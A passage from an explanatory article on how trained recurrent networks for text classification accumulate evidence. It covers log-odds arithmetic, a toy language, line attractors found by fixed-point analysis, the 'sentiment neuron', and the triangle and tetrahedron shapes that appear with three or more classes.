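# How recurrent networks encode accumulated evidence and class decisions in their hidden states

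## What does it mean for a recurrent network to accumulate evidence?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each element to the next. People use RNNs for tasks such as classifying text, for example deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether a news item belongs under sports or business. The relevant information may appear anywhere in the text. The network answers only after the last word and cannot go back to earlier ones, so the vector must by then contain everything the decision depends on.

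The standard account of what the hidden state holds comes from two papers by overlapping teams. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analyzed networks trained to judge reviews in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They concluded that in nearly all cases the key operation was counting positive and negative words. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to more than two classes in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*. In both papers, each word adds to a stored total, and the final total determines the class. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still describes recurrent classifiers this way.

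### From tokens to a class

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a vector $x_t$, where $t$ is its position. With a tiny vocabulary the vector can be one-hot, meaning it has one entry per word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. For real text, Aitken and colleagues kept the 32,768 most common words and had the network learn a vector of 128 numbers for each.

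The vector that the network carries along is its hidden state, $h_t$. At every position the same learned rule, the update function $F$, computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current token:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The simplest design, the vanilla RNN, uses $F(h, x) = \tanh(Uh + Bx)$, where $U$ and $B$ are matrices of learned weights and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that the hidden states of such networks tend in practice to reflect mostly recent tokens, a problem that gated designs address. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, so a 1 keeps an entry and a 0 erases it. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) uses a gate $g$ to blend the old state with a newly computed candidate $c$, giving $h_t = g \cdot h_{t-1} + (1-g) \cdot c$. The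 long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector alongside the first, with separate gates for deleting from it, adding to it and passing on its contents. Aitken and colleagues count both vectors as the LSTM's hidden state, which therefore has 512 numbers in their networks for real text.

After the last token, at position $T$, a linear readout turns the hidden state into one number per class, the logit:

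$$y_i = r_i \cdot h_T + b_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the readout vector of class $i$ (a row of the output matrix $W$) and $b_i$ is a constant bias. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, $p_i = e^{y_i} / \sum_j e^{y_j}$. The network chooses the class with the largest logit.

The network is trained on labelled examples. For each one, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.12 if that probability was 0.89, and 2.21 if it was 0.11. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the loss in this set-up depends only on the final classification, with no loss terms for earlier tokens. Nobody specifies what the hidden state should contain after the fifth word, so any record of the evidence there developed during training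 because it helped the network reach the final answer.

### Why adding is the right thing to do

Suppose that the tokens are independent given the class: once it is settled that a review is positive, knowing one of its words gives no further help in guessing the others. The probability of the whole text is then a product of one factor per token, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For two classes, Bayes' rule gives

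$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)}{P(-\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{P(x_t\mid +)}{P(x_t\mid -)}$$

The left side is the log-odds of a positive review. The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before reading any tokens, and each later term is the log-likelihood ratio of one token. This is the naive Bayes classifier, which Jurafsky and Martin trace to 1961 work on subject categories.

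Suppose "great" is four times as likely to appear in positive reviews as in negative ones, and "awful" is eight times as likely to appear in negative ones. A review contains three "great" and one "awful", the other words are neutral, and the two classes are equally common. The odds that the review is positive are 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 8, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, about 0.89. In natural logarithms, each "great" adds 1.39 and "awful" subtracts 2.08, for a total of +2.08. If the words arrive in the order great, great, awful, great, the running odds are 4, 16, 2 and 8, and every other order also ends at 8. If only one review in ten is positive, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same four words raise the probability to only 0.47, so the review is classified as negative. A network can put the prior into its starting state or into the readout's bias.

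Cross-entropy training pushes the network toward this, because the average loss is lowest when the output probabilities equal the true ones. In a two-class network with a linear readout, the difference between the two logits should then equal the sum above.

Storing the log-odds rather than the probability also matters, because it lets the network use the same step for a given word whatever the starting point. In the example, the first "great" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80 and a third in a row raises it only from 0.94 to 0.98, but each adds 1.39 to the log-odds. *OPPO* (2026), a method for assigning credit to individual tokens in a language model's reasoning, uses the same recursion for the log-odds that the reasoning will succeed. It derives from this that a token can shift the probability by at most a quarter of the size of its log-likelihood ratio.

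With more than two classes, each token contributes a list of log-likelihoods, one per class, and the running sum of those lists is a score vector. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the relative scores, which are found by subtracting the average over classes from each score. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) works this out for a task with $K$ options in which each round gives evidence about one of them. After centring, evidence of size $\delta$ for that option adds $\delta(1 - 1/K)$ to its score and subtracts $\delta/K$ from each of the others. Summing these centred steps yields the same beliefs as full Bayesian updating. The paper then uses a parameter $\beta$ to weight each step by its age. Accumulation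 is exact at $\beta = 0$. Positive values favour recent evidence and negative values favour the earliest, and a trained network could err in either direction.

Real text routinely breaks the independence assumption. Reviewers repeat themselves, and a second "great" adds less evidence than the first. Jurafsky and Martin report that for sentiment it often helps to count each word at most once per document. In the example above, that would leave one "great" against one "awful", giving odds of 1 to 2 and a negative verdict. Negation is a bigger problem, because "didn't like" contains a positive word. The log-odds still add up without independence, since the chain rule of probability splits the probability of any text into one factor per token, given the tokens before it. But each token's contribution then depends on what came earlier, so the network has to compute it from context instead of using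 a fixed value.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared recurrent networks with a baseline bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and sums a learned weight for each word. On Yelp reviews, the baseline reached 93.4% accuracy, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network, a GRU. On IMDB film reviews, it scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent designs, the best of which reached 88.0%. A network that had learned only to add up word weights would therefore still classify most of these reviews correctly.

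### A toy language and a network built by hand

It is hard to check whether a network counts evidence in real reviews, because nobody knows the true evidence value of each word. Aitken and colleagues therefore made up a language in which these values are known. For $N$ classes, it has $N + 1$ words: one evidence word for each class, evid₁ to evid$_N$, and "neutral". A phrase is a string of $L$ words. Each evidence word adds 1 to the score of its own class only, and "neutral" adds nothing. The phrase's label is the class with the highest score, or the lowest-numbered of the tied classes if there is a tie.

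Labeling a phrase by its most frequent evidence word is the Bayesian choice under simple assumptions. Suppose the classes have equal priors, each evidence word is, say, four times as likely under its own class as under any other, and "neutral" is equally likely under all classes. The log-likelihood of a phrase under class $i$ is then 1.39 times the count of evid$_i$, plus a term common to all classes, so the class with the highest count is the most probable.

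Phrases built by drawing each word at random rarely have lopsided scores, so Aitken and colleagues drew uniformly over the possible score vectors in their main experiments. With three classes and ten-word phrases, there are 286 possible score vectors, so a phrase made up entirely of evid₁ turns up on average once in 286 draws, compared with about once in a million under word-by-word sampling. They report that the two methods gave qualitatively the same results, as did phrases of varying length.

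A network that solves this language exactly takes one line to write down:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + Bx_t$$

For three classes the hidden state has three entries and starts at zero. The token vector $x_t$ is one-hot with four slots, and

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first three columns are the steps for the three evidence words, and the column of zeros is the step for "neutral". The readout vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the logits are the counts. This is a vanilla RNN with $U$ set to the identity matrix and the tanh removed. A token's deflection is the change it causes in the hidden state, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. In this network, the deflection depends only on the token.

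An eight-word phrase runs through it as follows.

| Token | Hidden state | Relative score | Class ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | three-way tie |
| evid₂ | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33) | 2 |
| neutral | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33) | 2 |
| evid₁ | (1, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, −0.67) | 1 and 2 tie |
| evid₂ | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 2 |
| evid₃ | (1, 2, 1) | (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33) | 2 |
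| neutral | (1, 2, 1) | (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33) | 2 |
| evid₁ | (2, 2, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, −0.67) | 1 and 2 tie |
| evid₂ | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | 2 |

The phrase belongs to class 2. Softmax gives that class a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.24 for class 1 and 0.09 for class 3. The ties halfway through don't affect the classification, because it depends only on the last row. If a phrase ends in a tie, the labelling rule chooses the lower-numbered class, and starting the state at (0.2, 0.1, 0) instead of zero produces that result.

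The fourth and eighth rows after the start have different hidden states, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 1), but the same relative score. The four words between them added one count to every class, which doesn't change the decision. A network could therefore store only the relative score. Its entries always sum to zero, so three classes need only two independent numbers. This reduction determines the shapes that Aitken and colleagues found in trained networks, such as a triangle for three classes.

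The hand-built network also suggests a precise definition: a network accumulates evidence if its hidden state depends on past words only through the running score. Two phrases with the same total scores therefore produce the same hidden state, whatever the order of their words. With three classes, there are 1,048,576 possible ten-word phrases, but they produce only 286 distinct score vectors and 166 distinct relative scores.

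### What a trained network might do instead

A trained network does not have to work this way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every unit of an LSTM (each entry of its hidden state) over the first 150 tokens of a review, and described the traces as "inscrutable". No unit was obviously counting good or bad words.

That alone is weak evidence against counting. If we multiply the hand-built network's hidden state by any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $B$ by $QB$, and replace the readout matrix $W$ by $WQ^{-1}$, the logits stay the same for every phrase. But a single unit may now hold 0.6 times the first count, minus 0.7 times the second, plus 0.4 times the third. Nothing in training favors keeping each count in its own unit. The GRUs that Aitken and colleagues trained on the toy language had 128 units, so there are infinitely many ways to spread three counts across them.

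Single units are sometimes easier to interpret. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports accumulation dynamics in 72.9% of the LSTM units of an agent trained to judge the direction of visual motion. The two findings are compatible because a mixture of running totals can rise steadily without representing any one class.

More seriously, correct answers do not show what the network has stored. A complete record of a ten-word phrase in the three-class language takes only 40 bits, which would fit easily into 128 units, so a network could in principle keep the whole record and count at the end. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) tested networks on other tasks, including Kalman filtering, which tracks a changing quantity from noisy readings. Its recurrent networks gave close to Bayes-optimal estimates without compressing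 their inputs to the few numbers that the optimal estimate requires.

Another obstacle is that a GRU's state is bounded. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate whose entries lie between −1 and 1, so entries that start in that range stay there. A count that grows by equal steps would eventually exceed those bounds, so the network can at best approximate an exact integrator over some range of lengths.

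Testing whether a network accumulates evidence requires measuring the hidden state as a whole. If it does, a neutral word should leave the state almost unchanged, or close to a fixed point in the terms of dynamical-systems theory. The same evidence word should also push the state in the same direction early and late in a phrase, and the readout should respond to movement in that direction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started with measurements for two classes, where the entire relative score is a single number.

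## How does a network keep a running balance between two classes?

A two-class network needs to store only one number, the lead of positive over negative evidence. A hidden state with hundreds of entries can hold this number as a position along a line, with positive words moving the state one way and negative words the other. When a neutral word arrives, the state must stay where it is, at any point on the line. It must also return to the line if something pushes it off. A line with both properties is called a line attractor.

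Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for such a line in four designs: the vanilla RNN, the GRU, the LSTM and the update gate RNN (UGRNN), a simpler relative of the GRU. They trained each design on 50,000 IMDB film reviews, on 500,000 Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. For each of the twelve combinations of design and dataset, they analyzed the network that did best on validation data. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp.

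They first applied principal component analysis (PCA) to all the hidden states that the LSTM passed through while reading 1,000 test reviews. PCA finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most and gives each direction's share of the total variance. The top two or three directions held about 90% of the variance, whereas the variance in an untrained LSTM's states was spread over many more. In a plot of the top two directions, each review's path started near the middle and moved in small steps toward one end or the other. "Amazing" and "great" moved the state toward one end, "bad" and "horrible" moved it toward the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

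That looks like a line attractor, but the plot alone can't show whether the network keeps its total when evidence stops arriving. Reviews full of opinion words could trace similar paths even if the state slid back toward the middle after each word.

### Finding the states where the network rests

The method for settling this comes from computational neuroscience. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching a trained network for fixed points, the states that the update function returns unchanged. In the form that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used, the search minimizes

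$$q(h) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of units and the input is zero. This is the squared distance between a state and its successor, averaged over units, and it equals zero only at an exact fixed point. The weights stay frozen during the search, and gradient descent adjusts $h$ instead.

Each search ends at one point, which can depend on the starting state, so Sussillo and Barak ran many searches from states that the network had visited while doing its task. This also keeps the searches in the part of the space that the network uses, because a fixed point that the state never approaches when the network reads text would not help explain classification.

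Many of the useful points are only approximately fixed. For example, a single unit that follows $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$ when the input is zero has only one exact fixed point, at 0. But a state of 0.05 becomes 0.04996 at the next step, which gives a $q$ of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and after 100 steps it is still about 0.046. A state of 0.5 drops to 0.46 in one step. The unit could therefore use a short range of states around zero as a memory for a hundred tokens.

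Sussillo and Barak found the same thing on a larger scale in a network of 100 units trained to output the average of the last two pulses it received, which requires storing two numbers. Their search revealed a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, of which only two were true fixed points. When they ran the network from points on the sheet for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted along it, but a normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the whole sheet was effectively fixed during a trial.

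Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted a state as an approximate fixed point if $q$ was below 10⁻⁸, so one step with zero input changes a typical unit by less than 0.0001. They found about 500 such points for each architecture, and other thresholds gave similar results. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the points lay along a curve whose main axis lined up with the readout vector. Locally linear embedding, which recovers positions along a curve from points in the full high-dimensional space, gave each fixed point a coordinate between −1 and 1. These coordinates agreed with the positions in the PCA plot.

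They also checked that the network stays near this curve while reading. They started it from randomly chosen states it had visited on test reviews and ran it without input. The state almost stopped moving within a few steps, and often moved little from the start.

No word has a vector of exactly zero, but the average word vector was within 0.008 of zero, and using the average as the input instead of zero didn't change the results.

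### How long the network remembers a push

Finding a curve of resting states shows that the network can hold a total. How long it holds one depends on what happens to small displacements. Near a fixed point $h^*$, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the update function with a linear rule for the displacement $\Delta h = h - h^*$:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

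The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ is a square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which unit $i$'s next value changes with unit $j$'s current value. The input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ gives the corresponding rates for the entries of the token vector. Both matrices vary from one fixed point to another.

Sussillo and Barak worked out when this linear approximation is valid around a point where the network's state is slow but not fixed. The displacement from the point must be large enough for its linear effect to outweigh the remaining drift, but small enough that the curvature of the update function doesn't matter. Both conditions are easier to meet at slower points.

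Applying the linear rule repeatedly shows that the linearized network's final displacement is a sum of contributions from each word. A word followed by $k$ more tokens contributes $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x$. Early and late words may not have equal weight, because each contribution is multiplied by $J^{\text{rec}}$ once for every later token.

Eigenvectors make the effect of those repeated multiplications easy to read. A right eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which it does so. A displacement along such a direction changes by a factor of $\lambda^k$ over $k$ tokens. (Some eigenvalues are complex, in which case the displacement also rotates, but the magnitude $|\lambda|$ still sets the rate of decay.) Setting $|\lambda|^k$ equal to $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant of a decaying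 mode, measured in tokens:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\left|\ln|\lambda|\right|}$$

After $\tau$ tokens, about 37% of the displacement is left. The following values are calculated from the formula. The last column uses 175 tokens because the average Yelp review has about 175 words.

| Eigenvalue magnitude | Time constant (tokens) | Share left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | practically none |
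| 0.9 | 9.5 | practically none |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |

Small differences in an eigenvalue near 1 therefore matter a great deal. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 would preserve the displacement indefinitely, and one above 1 would make it grow.

In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two had time constants of about 100. All other modes decayed faster, so a change to the hidden state in most directions soon disappears. Only the few slow modes, called integration modes, keep evidence long enough for it to add up from the start of a review to its end. The same pattern held at fixed points all along the curve, with a slowest time constant of hundreds to thousands of tokens.

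Maheswaranathan and colleagues restricted the rest of their analysis to the slowest mode, though they noted that several modes probably contribute to performance. A time constant of 100 tokens is short for an average review but long enough to retain most of the evidence from its last few sentences, so the single line is a simplification even for this network.

### What a word adds and where the total is stored

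For each mode, the left eigenvector $\ell$ determines how much of a word's effect on the hidden state goes into the mode, and the right eigenvector $v$ is the direction in which the mode stores it. The two vectors are parallel if the Jacobian is symmetric, but a trained network's Jacobian need not be.

A network with two units shows the difference. Suppose that

$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

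The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The eigenvalue 1 has right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 1). Every state of the form $(c, 0)$ is a fixed point, so the horizontal axis is a line attractor.

Now suppose that "great" pushes the state by (0, 1), entirely in the second unit. Over the next three neutral tokens, the displacement becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), then (0.875, 0.125). It approaches (1, 0), which is entirely in the first unit. The dot product of the initial push with the left eigenvector is 1, and multiplying the right eigenvector by this number gives the limit. A word that pushes the state by (1, −1) has a larger initial effect than "great", but the dot product of its push with the left eigenvector is zero, so the effect halves with every token and disappears.

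Adding the readout completes the account. Let $w$ be the readout vector of the positive class minus that of the negative class, so that $w \cdot h_T$ is the difference between the two logits, apart from a bias. Combining this with the linear rule, a word followed by $k$ tokens changes the difference by

$$\sum_a (w \cdot v_a)\;\lambda_a^{k}\;(\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}}x)$$

where the sum runs over the modes. For each mode, the last factor is the amount that the mode picks up from the word, the middle factor is the share that survives, and the first factor is the weight that the readout gives to the mode's direction. If only the slowest mode matters and its eigenvalue is close to 1, the word's contribution is roughly $(w \cdot v_1)(\ell_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}}x)$, wherever it appears in the review. In a network that gives correct probabilities for text with independent words, this product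 should equal the word's log-likelihood ratio, such as the 1.39 for "great" in the earlier example.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured these parts separately. They first calculated $J^{\text{inp}}x$, a word's immediate effect on the state, for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much smaller effects. They then took the dot product of each effect with $\ell_1$. Across the fixed points, the average was close to zero for neutral words and large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs. A word therefore counts in much the same way whether the review so far has been very positive or very negative.

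The researchers classified words as positive, negative or neutral by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier trained on the task. The result therefore shows that the network's slowest mode treats words as a word-counting model does, but it does not independently check whether either model has the right value for each word.

Across the fixed points, the right eigenvector $v_1$ overlapped strongly with the main axis of the fixed-point curve, far more than randomly drawn directions did. The curve also lined up with the readout vector, so the slowest mode stores the total along a direction that affects the output. Aitken and colleagues later examined LSTMs with three or more classes and again found that only a few modes were both slow and aligned with the fixed points.

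It is easier to see why a network might need separate directions for picking up and storing evidence in a task where the relevant input changes. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained vanilla RNNs with 128 units on two streams of noisy numbers. A separate cue indicated which stream to add up. The networks had one line attractor for each cue. In each case, the left eigenvector, which Smith et al. call the selection vector, overlapped strongly with the relevant stream and was nearly perpendicular to the other. The irrelevant stream still moved the network's state but had almost no effect on the total.

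### Accuracy, and networks that solve the task differently

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same arrangement in nearly all of the twelve networks. The table lists the networks' test accuracies alongside those of the bag-of-words baseline.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
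| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

Only five of the twelve networks beat bag-of-words. Three are the gated designs on Yelp, with margins of 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The other two are the GRU and the LSTM on the Stanford sentences, but their margins of half a point or less could easily be chance, because with a test set of 2,000 sentences each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. On IMDB, every recurrent network did worse than bag-of-words.

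These results fit the claim that the networks mostly count words, since a network that did much more should beat a word counter more often. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks' advantage came partly from handling negations such as "not bad", but those networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp. The IMDB figures also show that learning to count with a recurrent network can be harder than fitting word weights directly, because the network must also learn to preserve the total over a long review. The gated networks may have done better on Yelp because it provided ten times as many reviews to learn from.

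The clearest exception to the line attractor is the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp. Its hidden states showed an unstable oscillation, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe as a different solution. It still classified 92.96% of the reviews correctly, less than half a percentage point below the bag-of-words model, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that it worked differently.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested how much ordinary training favors line attractors. They used a task like that of Smith and colleagues, where a cue selects which of two noisy streams to add up. They trained 40 networks in the usual way, using four scales for the initial weights and ten random seeds for each, and all 40 developed lines of approximate fixed points. They then trained more networks with a penalty that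 grew with how well a linear map could predict a reference network's activity from the new network's activity. They excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, because any network that solves the task must share it.

The penalized networks still learned to integrate, but their states oscillated and no longer moved along slow points. The shape of a state's path showed which stream the network was adding up, whereas in an ordinary network the region the state occupies shows this. The ordinary networks typically performed better under training conditions, but one of the penalized networks did moderately better when the input was very noisy.

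So a recurrent network can keep a running total without a line attractor, although ordinary training on this task produced one every time. It's hard to generalize from this to text classification, though. Qian and Pehlevan's networks had to output the current total at every step, which rewards keeping it in a readable form throughout, while a review classifier only has to produce an answer at the end.

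Later accounts mostly treat the result as well established. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a review, still cites the line attractor as the way sentiment classifiers integrate evidence. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, adds that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. But the arrangement changes with the task. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* reports an unexpected arrangement of fixed points in networks that sort short user requests by intent. Its details also depended on the type of recurrent cell and the network's settings.

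### Where the linear description fails

Eigenvectors and time constants describe the linearized network, so their usefulness depends on how closely the linearized network matches the real one. To test this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the LSTM's true state at each token, predicted the next state using the linear approximation around the nearest fixed point, and compared the prediction with the actual next state. The typical error was about 10% of the length of the state vector.

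That standard is less demanding than it may sound, because the error is relative to the whole state and most words barely change it. If a word moves the state by 5% of the state's length, predicting no movement gives an error of only 5%. Showing that the linearization captures the effect of words would require comparing its error with the error of predicting no movement.

When the linear system ran on its own for many tokens, its errors accumulated and its path diverged from the LSTM's. Its classification accuracy was much worse than the full network's. An integrator is especially vulnerable to this because it retains errors for as long as it retains evidence. Suppose the linear version adds an error of 0.01 to the log-odds at each token, always in the same direction. With a time constant of 1,000 tokens, the total error reaches about 1.6 after 175 tokens, which is more than one "great" contributed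 in the earlier example.

Yet when Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a linear network directly, its accuracy was only around 3% below the LSTM's. The linearized LSTM's poor result therefore comes from approximation errors and is little evidence that classifying reviews requires nonlinear computation. It does mean that no single set of eigenvectors can accurately approximate the trained LSTM over a whole review.

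Switching between linear systems helps in some cases. Sussillo and Barak had already replaced their moving-average network with a series of linear systems, using the one for the closest slow point at each moment. Over the response to a single pulse, the mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for shifting the previous value into its new place.

Smith and colleagues point out two further difficulties. First, the search returns a collection of fixed points without specifying which one applies to a given state, so choosing the nearest is a convention. Second, the usual justification for linearizing is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear version near a hyperbolic fixed point, meaning one where no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. An ideal line attractor has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line,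 so the theorem doesn't apply to the case of interest here. Smith and colleagues report that this has not caused major problems in practice.

One method trains the recurrent network together with a second system that switches between linearizations of it. At every step, an auxiliary network chooses a point to linearize around, and the second system updates its state using the recurrent network's Jacobians at that point. The training loss penalizes chosen points that are not approximately fixed points, as well as any difference between the states of the two systems. After training, the switching system could run through entire trials with much less error than standard linearization, even though only the standard method received the true previous state at each step.

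Those trials lasted 25 steps, far fewer than the number of words in a typical Yelp review. Joint training can also change the network's solution. The solution stayed much the same on the integration task, but on a task that required remembering three binary values, an ordinary GRU had stable fixed points with unstable ones between them, and joint training replaced these with eight marginally stable points. The method thus gives a clear account of the jointly trained network, but that account may not hold for a network trained in the ordinary way.

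Another option is to use a network for which linearization is exact. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) studies recurrent networks made of piecewise-linear units. The state space of such a network divides into regions, each with its own exact linear rule plus a constant, so solving one linear equation per region gives the candidate fixed points. This approach doesn't apply directly to the GRU and the LSTM because their gates are smooth.

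### One neuron or a direction across many

Before the line attractor account, the best-known explanation of how a recurrent network stores sentiment involved a single unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's final state and noticed that one unit had an unusually strong influence. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They called this one the sentiment unit, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron".

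The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1, the network produced favorable reviews such as "Best hammock ever!". When they held it at −1, the network produced mostly complaints, though some still contained positive sentences.

The earlier argument that nothing favors keeping a count in its own unit applies to linear networks. Gates weaken that argument because they multiply each unit separately, which gives individual units a special status. Radford and colleagues suggested that this might encourage single-unit codes, but they left the question open.

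Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much classification accuracy depends on the sentiment neuron by removing it from the classifier's features and retraining the classifier. On IMDB, accuracy fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On the Stanford sentences, it rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%, while a classifier using only the sentiment neuron reached 88.52%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the one using only the sentiment neuron.

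Much of the information about sentiment was therefore spread across other units. The network may still need the sentiment neuron, though, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input, and it continued to influence the other units as the network processed text. When Radford and colleagues changed its value inside the running network, the output changed. So the unit can have a causal role and still be one of many that carry the same information.

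Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the final state was sensitive to the end of the text. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence from the Stanford set, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding one such word to the much longer IMDB reviews had little effect, but adding ten lowered accuracy to about 50%. They concluded that the last words have too much influence, which may be right, but the test can't distinguish this from ordinary counting. Ten extra words that each add 1.39 to the log-odds would shift the total by 13.9, enough to overturn most negative verdicts no matter where in the review the words appeared.

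A sentiment neuron is compatible with a line attractor. The position along the line is a weighted sum over all units, so a unit with a large weight will track the total closely. That unit alone then gives a good estimate of the total, and many weaker units together can give an equally good one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied networks trained directly on sentiment labels rather than on next-byte prediction. The traces of most units looked uninterpretable, even though the state as a whole moved along a simple curve. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) reports a similar pattern in large language models. A single direction in the activations captured most of the sentiment information, and changing the activations along it affected the models' behavior.

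## What shape does the hidden state take with three or more classes?

With two classes, a trained network stores the lead of one class over the other as a position along a line. With three classes, such as world affairs, sports and business news, there are two independent leads, so if the network stores nothing else, its hidden states should lie on a plane. With $N$ classes, they should occupy $N-1$ dimensions.

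Aitken and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the tools that the sentiment study had used for two classes: PCA, a search for approximate fixed points, and linearization around those points. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs on three kinds of task. For each, they used both real text and a synthetic language in which every word's evidence value is known.

| Task | Real text | Synthetic counterpart | Shape of the hidden states |
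|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive categories | AG News, DBPedia | One evidence word per class | Simplex in $N-1$ dimensions |
| Star ratings | Yelp, Amazon | Words with a sentiment and an intensity | Plane |
| Independent labels | GoEmotions | Words for and against each label | Square or cube |

AG News contains news articles in four categories, and DBPedia contains summaries of Wikipedia articles in 14. The Yelp and Amazon reviews have ratings from one to five stars. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments that human readers tagged with emotions, and one comment can have several tags.

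### Triangles and tetrahedra

For the three-class toy language, two principal components explained over 97% of the variance in the hidden states, which filled a triangle. Phrases with little evidence stayed near the middle, and phrases dominated by one evidence word ended near a corner. The approximate fixed points also filled a triangle, so the network could hold any mixture of relative scores while it read neutral words. Aitken and colleagues tested up to ten classes and found that, for $N$ classes, $N-1$ components always explained over 95% of the variance.

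The hidden states took the same shapes on real news articles from AG News. Without the science and technology category, the final hidden states formed a triangle with world, sports and business at the corners. Words typical of one category pushed the state toward that category's corner. With all four categories, the final states formed a tetrahedron.

The 95% figure only sets an upper limit on the dimension. Nine components could hold 95% of the variance even if the network hardly used the ninth. In a regular simplex with ten classes, each of the nine directions would hold an equal share of about 11%, so any eight would hold only about 89%. Showing that a network uses all nine requires checking that the total drops by about 11 percentage points when the ninth is left out.

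PCA can also overestimate the dimension, because it counts straight directions and the stored states may lie on a curve. One number is enough to locate a point on a half circle, but if the points are spread evenly along it, the top principal component explains 84% of their variance. With a threshold of 95% of the variance, PCA would count the half circle as two-dimensional.

Aitken and colleagues therefore compared several measures of dimension. One is the participation ratio, which needs no threshold. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the principal components, it equals

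$$D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

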